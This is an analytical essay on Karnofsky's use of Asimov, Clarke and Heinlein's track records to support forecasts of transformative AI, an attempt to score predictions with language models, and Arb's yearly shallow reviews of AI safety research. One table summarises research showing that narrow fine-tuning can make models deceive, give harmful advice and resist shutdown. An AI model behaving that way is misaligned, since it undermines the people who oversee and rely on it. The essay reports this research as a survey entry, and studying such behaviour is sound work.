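Karnofsky argues that forecasts of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) should be more reliable than the three writers' predictions. The writers guessed casually, with little reasoning and no probabilities, and still got many non-obvious things right. The AI forecasts draw on much more work, including surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours. Even if these forecasts are only as good as Asimov's guesses, or as bad as Heinlein's, he thinks the stakes are high enough that we should take them seriously.

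The hit rates from the first step are hard to judge because they depend on how difficult the predictions were. Somebody can score 100% by predicting that wars will continue, and an excellent forecaster may score only 5% when predicting the exact year of each invention. Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark and asks readers to look at the predictions themselves.

The difficulty ratings show that the writers differed in how bold their predictions were. Asimov and Clarke each had 28 predictions rated 4 or 5, but Asimov made 66 in total and Clarke made 325. More than 90% of Clarke's predictions were therefore no bolder than "speculative but on trend" on Arb's scale, which is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's remark that they "tend to be pretty nonobvious". On the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein 1 right and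 16 wrong.

The people who rated difficulty already knew what had happened. An invention that everyone now uses can look as if it had been on trend all along, which would lower the difficulty ratings of hits but not misses and make the writers' record on hard predictions look worse than it was. A detailed hit can also look more prescient than it was, which would make their record look better. I can't tell which effect is larger, but the ratings were certainly unstable. Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let us contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. This prediction was in Karnofsky's strictest category when he drafted his post, but Arb later lowered its difficulty from 4 to 3, which removed it from the category. Karnofsky disagreed with the change and thought the prediction more impressive than any that still qualified as a 4.

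The strictest category, difficult predictions about pure technology with a definite date, is the closest to a forecast about AI, but it contains few predictions. Asimov's 83% there comes from five hits and one miss, with four ambiguous cases left out. His rate would fall to 67% if one hit became a miss, or to 50% if the ambiguous cases counted as misses. Clarke had six hits and five misses, and Heinlein had no hits and one miss.

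The second step depends on the assumption that more work makes long-range forecasts better. Karnofsky calls this his guess, and one of his own comparisons is evidence against it. *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967, drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, according to Open Philanthropy. Richard Albright assessed its 100 predictions about technology in 2002 and found about 45% accurate. The three science fiction writers together scored 44%, so the professionals did much more work for about the same score, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Kahn and Wiener may have chosen harder questions. Muehlhauser read Kahn and Wiener as being 90–95% sure of their predictions and concluded that they had been grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that being overconfident is different from having nothing useful to say,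 and that people often get 40–50% of interesting predictions right while sounding far too certain.

For another view, Spicer refers readers to an analysis by the programmer Dan Luu, which is much harsher. Luu scored the people on Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had got 7% of his predictions right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others had been too vague, or had looked too far ahead, to score properly. Luu counted near misses as misses and refused to score statements that could hardly turn out false. Arb was more generous and gave full marks, for example, to a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport.

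Even after counting near misses as misses, Luu found that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had done much better than the listed futurists. Luu's stronger objection is that hit rates on vague predictions are weak evidence about precise ones, such as a date for transformative AI. Arb's data collector had conceded much of this premise by agreeing with a reader that most of the entries were extremely far from the kind of question modern forecasters answer. I think this problem weakens Karnofsky's argument more than any of the disputed scores do.

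Luu also doubts that modern methods help as much as Karnofsky thinks. The accurate forecasters Luu found, such as early Microsoft executives, knew their field deeply and criticized their own past mistakes. Luu picked them from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. Luu argues that putting a probability on a forecast adds little if the forecast depends on a guess. In one of the Open Philanthropy reports behind Karnofsky's case, the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88%, depending mostly on how much cheaper computing becomes, and Luu found no good basis for the price drop the report assumed.

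Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about Kurzweil, who made many predictions in a 1999 book. *Assessing Kurzweil* had nine volunteers judge his predictions for 2009, split into 172 statements. Karnofsky reports about as many true or weakly true verdicts as false or weakly false ones. For the 2019 predictions, 52% of the verdicts were flatly false, and false or weakly false verdicts outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that the 2019 percentages pool all the volunteers' votes, and that if you average the votes on each prediction, only 3 of 105 count as true, compared with 12% of the pooled votes. However, the same averaging reduces the flatly false share from 52% to about 30%, because any disagreement among the volunteers pulls a prediction towards the middle. So Luu has shown that the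 volunteers disagreed a lot, which is a good reason to distrust the figures, but not that Kurzweil did worse.

The last step of Karnofsky's argument barely depends on the data. If a record like Heinlein's, with one hit in 17 difficult predictions, is good enough, it is hard to imagine a result that would have changed the conclusion. The conclusion depends mostly on the high stakes, since even a 6% chance of something that transforms the world is worth preparing for, and that is clear without 475 files of old essays. The files are useful for answering the extreme form of Cowen's objection, that nobody can say anything meaningful about the long-run future, because the three writers sometimes did. Some readers replied that the AI predictions are far wilder than anything in the data, and they have a point. The closest entry I know of is Clarke's prediction that by 2019 AI would be "flirting with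 the beginnings of human-level abilities". Arb scored it as ambiguous, with the note "Not right but not totally wrong". A few years later it would have scored better. As the previous section described, forecasters have lately tended to underestimate AI progress.

Karnofsky also had a stake in the result. He had been defending the most-important-century thesis in public, he set the task, and he wrote the summary that most people read (it is unclear whether he or Open Philanthropy paid). Several things limit how much this could have distorted the result. He explained how he had picked the writers and said he hadn't done the same exercise on other writers and discarded the results, though he had briefly googled the chosen writers' predictions to see whether they looked relevant. Arb published the data, so anyone can redo the count. He also presented his verdict of "fine" as a judgement call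 that others might make differently. Arb was no more enthusiastic than he was. In its abstract, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) describes the writers as not great but not terrible, and concludes that "Maybe doing futurism works fine."

### Automating the method

Three writers are a small sample, and scoring more by hand is expensive. In 2025 Jonny Spicer of Sage, an organisation that builds forecasting tools, tested whether language models could extract and score the predictions instead. The test covered one article, which Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star*. Spicer had first tried the *New York Times* article, but the model's content filter kept blocking it.

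OpenAI's GPT-4o was too inconsistent for the job, finding 6 to 17 predictions in the same text. The company's reasoning model o1 was steadier, finding 12 to 17. In a run that Spicer considered typical, o1 found 15 predictions where Arb had found 14. It matched 10 of Arb's and gave 7 of them the same score. It missed predictions of a space station and a return to the Moon, and two about birth rates. Spicer suspects that o1 merged the first two with other predictions about space and excluded the other two as unrelated to technology.

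The model reproduced half of Arb's entries with the same score. That may overstate the agreement, because Spicer had found the model's scores generally harsher than Arb's and adjusted the instructions to bring them closer. Spicer didn't try to automate the difficulty ratings, which would have been the hardest part and which matter most for Karnofsky's argument. Gathering the texts, which had taken most of Arb's time, also stayed manual.

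Sage then asked readers whom it should score next, in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*. It planned reports on individual thinkers and a public ranking of many thinkers. Suggestions ranged from the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky to Napoleon. One reader was tempted to name the AI critic Gary Marcus, purely in the hope that he would look bad, but preferred a more or less random choice of people who had made AI predictions without being famous for them. This is close to the rule Karnofsky had used.

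## The yearly surveys of AI safety research

Arb's yearly surveys describe who is currently working on technical AI safety, what they are trying and why they think it will help. Arb calls each survey a shallow review because the authors aren't specialists in most of the work and spend only an hour or two on each entry.

Each entry describes a research agenda, a term that Arb uses loosely. The people working on an agenda may share a method, an aim or only a leader. Anthropic's attempt to trace the circuits inside its models is a cohesive agenda. "Iterative alignment", the routine work of training models to give better answers, has no leader, and Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on it.

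Leech (2024) wrote in a request for donations, *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, that the survey was for new researchers who want to know their options, anyone who wants to see where things stand, and funders who want to see what already has money. Leech thought putting all the links in one place was perhaps half the value. The introduction to the 2024 edition also listed policy staff, who need to know whom to ask.

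Leech and a collaborator who writes as Stag produced the first edition in 2023. They included any project they had heard of that at least one person had recently been working on, and warned readers that the survey probably contained more than ten false claims. Each entry also had a line for judging the project on matters such as secrecy and commitment to the common good. They put only question marks on this line, to remind researchers how little they know about each other, and removed it a year later as clutter.

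Leech had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, but wrote the 2023 edition without funding and never received any afterwards. The edition was popular. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought posts like it should come out every few months. According to Leech, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses it as a standard introduction.

### What an entry contains

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes emergent misalignment as a new agenda. This agenda concerns fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a particular task.

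| Field | Arb's entry, condensed |
|---|---|
| Summary | Fine-tuning on one narrow antisocial task can make a model misbehave generally, with deception, harmful advice, resistance to shutdown and extremist sympathies |
| Theory of change | Predict, detect and prevent this; find and strengthen the model's representation of "the good" |
| Approach | Behavioural |
| Target case | Pessimistic |
| Problems addressed | Goals that generalise wrongly to new situations; a superintelligence that can fool its human supervisors |
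| People | The group Truthful AI and nine researchers, including Jan Betley and Owain Evans |
| Staff | 10–50 full-time equivalents |
| Funding | Coefficient Giving, over $1 million |
| Outputs | 17 papers and posts |
| Critiques | 2 |

The theory of change is how the work would reduce risk if it succeeded. The problems come from a list by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple, and Arb guesses which of them each agenda would help with.

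The target case, an idea Arb took from the researcher Richard Ngo, is how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter. In the optimistic case, which Arb calls "optimistic" in its method notes but "average" in its entries, a model's written reasoning honestly reflects how it reaches its answers, and dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive people without any practice. The pessimistic case is anything in between. Arb also uses Ngo's scheme to classify each agenda's approach as engineering, studying behaviour, studying the algorithms inside a model, or supplying concepts through mathematics and philosophy.

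A newcomer can learn a lot from this in two minutes, but the numbers are less useful. A range of 10 to 50 people covers very different amounts of effort, and some ranges are proportionally wider, such as the 2 to 20 staff in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), an entry on the survey's website about using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Readers also can't add up the outputs across entries, because Arb lets the same work belong to several agendas. One OpenAI paper on emergent misalignment appears in four places. The critiques are listed only as links, so readers learn that somebody objected but not whether the objection was any good.

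### How Arb finds and sorts the work

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | Not stated | About 1 hour | About 2 hours |
| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Main sources | What the authors had heard of | The 2023 list, Alignment Forum posts, arXiv and conferences | Systematic searches of arXiv and forums, a year of Twitter, newsletters |
| Main division | Understanding models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, theory | Much the same, plus safety by design | Black-box and white-box work, plus several smaller groups |

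For the 2024 edition, the team collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, and reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty. It described its criterion for inclusion as "vibes".

The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team collected the first 300 or so links by hand, then switched to software. They included every paper on arXiv, the main repository for AI preprints, with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, plus all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They also added all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts on AI. A language model then removed irrelevant links and assigned the rest to agendas. This step systematically missed some items, so people went through a loosely filtered list and reclassified it by hand.

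The keyword search found only arXiv papers that contained one of the three phrases, although Arb Research describes the process as covering every arXiv paper on alignment. A paper on how models exploit flaws in their training tasks could easily contain none of the phrases, and Arb would then find it only if one of the 120 researchers had written it or someone had linked to it. The search also returned papers from other fields, such as work on sequence alignment, which the team had to remove.

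In one place Arb reports more than 3,000 candidate links and about 800 in the final list, but in another it reports more than 2,000 candidates and about 700 in the final list. Links added by hand may explain part of the difference.

The increase from 300 links to 800 is a poor measure of the field's growth. Arb estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised 300 links to 360. Most of the remaining increase must come from a more thorough search, which Arb also gives as a reason.

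The team tried to have AI sort the papers into agendas from scratch, but the results weren't very good, so the team itself revised the previous year's scheme. The main division is now between black-box work, which studies or changes what a model does, and white-box work, which looks at what happens inside it. Model evaluations had become so numerous that they got a top-level section. About ten friends in the field read the 80-page draft, and Arb then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best, though it doesn't report how many did.

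### Who paid for each edition

Leech raised money for the 2024 edition on Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to fund, and offered three versions. For $8,000, Arb would do 80 hours of work and rely on readers to correct mistakes. For $13,000, it would check details more carefully and write more synthesis. For $17,000, it would also add academic work and a glossy report for policy staff.

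Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher with a budget to give away on the site, paid for the $8,000 version. He wasn't convinced that much had changed since 2023, but thought newcomers would benefit from an updated list. He expected the cheaper version to contain more errors, but thought readers would find most of them and that a more expensive version would have errors too.

Open Philanthropy later gave $5,000, the second of its three published grants to Arb. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy wrote on the project page that Arb had already raised about $10,000 when his organisation found the project through a forum post by Manifund's Austin Chen. By the time Putz announced the grant, Leech had asked people to stop sending money because a private donor had offered to cover the rest. Manifund then received another $10,000 for the project, probably from that donor. This brought the total to about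 $25,000, a fifth of it from Open Philanthropy. The 2024 edition would almost certainly have come out without Open Philanthropy's grant.

Arb was charging $100 an hour ($8,000 for 80 hours), so $5,000 bought about 50 hours. That is less than half of the earlier estimate for this grant, which was three weeks based on a salary benchmark.

In a final report to donors, Leech wrote that all the money had gone on salaries and that the surplus would go towards the 2025 edition. Arb had dropped the glossy report meant for policy staff after comments from funders.

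The 2025 edition credits Coefficient Giving, but the amount isn't public and no published grant matches it. At two hours each, about 70 agendas would take 140 hours, or $14,000 at the 2024 rate. The searches, software and reviewing probably brought the true cost well above that, and the 2024 surplus covered some of it.

### Errors and omissions

The survey uses only public information. Arb Research tries to include early and hard-to-explain ideas, but says the survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. This limit matters most to readers looking for neglected ideas, because the method tends to miss ideas that have no paper yet. The survey also excludes misuse, policy, standards and the security of data centres. Arb warns that leaving out a person or paper is not strong evidence against them.

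Readers of the 2024 edition found several mistakes. Alex Altair, who studies the theory of agents, corrected almost every field in the entry on his own work: its name, people, target case, problems addressed and staff count, which he put at 2 rather than Arb's 1–10. Arb made the changes. Steven Byrnes pointed out that his agenda on human social instincts had disappeared since the 2023 edition, and Arb restored it. Another reader repeated a comment first made on the 2023 edition, that a supposed critique of one agenda was really a summary of it, which Arb had not fixed.

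Leech told donors that only Altair's entry had needed notable edits, which seems to understate the changes, given the restored agenda. Leech also said that this was not strong evidence that the rest was free of errors. That caution is right, since corrections come from people who read forums such as LessWrong and bother to comment, which leaves out academics who have never heard of the site. Arb had hoped for sign-off from more than half of the people covered, but thanked only 14 people for comments in the published version.

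The 2025 edition had a worse problem. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, wrote that all three papers in the company's entry, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, had invented titles, although the links led to real papers. The entry's only critique was also invented, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. The commenter supplied the correct titles and suspected that a language model was responsible. Arb doesn't seem to have replied, but it corrected the titles on the survey's website and removed the critique.

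When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the writing, the team answered that it had written the whole review itself and pointed to its notes on method. According to those notes, language models extracted details from papers and helped with the final formatting, one simple task at a time, and people checked the results closely, but some errors evidently got through.

Like the AE Studio entry, the entry on synthetic data contains mistakes. In it, Arb credits a paper on "inoculation prompting" to Said Boulite and others, but elsewhere names Nevan Wichers as the first author. Arb also credits a paper on unsupervised elicitation to Haotian Jiang and others there, but to Jiaxin Wen in another entry. The synthetic data entry's list of people includes Wichers and Wen but not Boulite or Jiang. Such mistakes do little harm to someone who clicks through to the paper, but they are more serious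 for anyone who uses the survey's data to count who is working on what.

### Following the money

The surveys were intended partly for funders from the start, and the 2023 edition had a line for each agenda's resources. Many of these lines had only a question mark, and many others gave the budget of a whole organisation. The $5.3 million spent by Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, appeared under two agendas, so adding up the figures would have counted it twice. The figure for a Berkeley research centre was two years old.

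In the 2024 edition, the authors wrote that they would ideally show funders how much each agenda had received, "but this proves to be hard". This is partly because donors mostly give to organisations and people, who may work on several agendas at once, and because companies rarely publish what they spend on a line of research. Open Philanthropy's grants are easier to look up than most, but a reader still had to point out that it had partly funded one of the groups in the survey.

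By 2025 Arb Research had stopped compiling funding figures, writing "We don't collate public funding figures", though a few remain, such as the million dollars for emergent misalignment. The compiled figures might have been the part most needed by a large funder such as Coefficient Giving, which knows what it has paid for itself and would learn more from seeing what everyone else pays for. The introduction also no longer mentions funders or policy staff as readers.

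There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy used any edition to choose a grant. Putz said the survey was worth supporting because it was useful as a reference, especially for newcomers, and the money came from the capacity-building programme. Open Philanthropy's influence on the survey is clearer, since Arb lists the funder's account of the research it wants to fund among the outputs on attacking models to find their flaws.

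No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, but the last two came out in December, so it may not be ready yet. The team has also talked about updating the survey continuously instead of once a year. It expects the field to eventually become too big to list by hand at this level of detail, even with help from language models.
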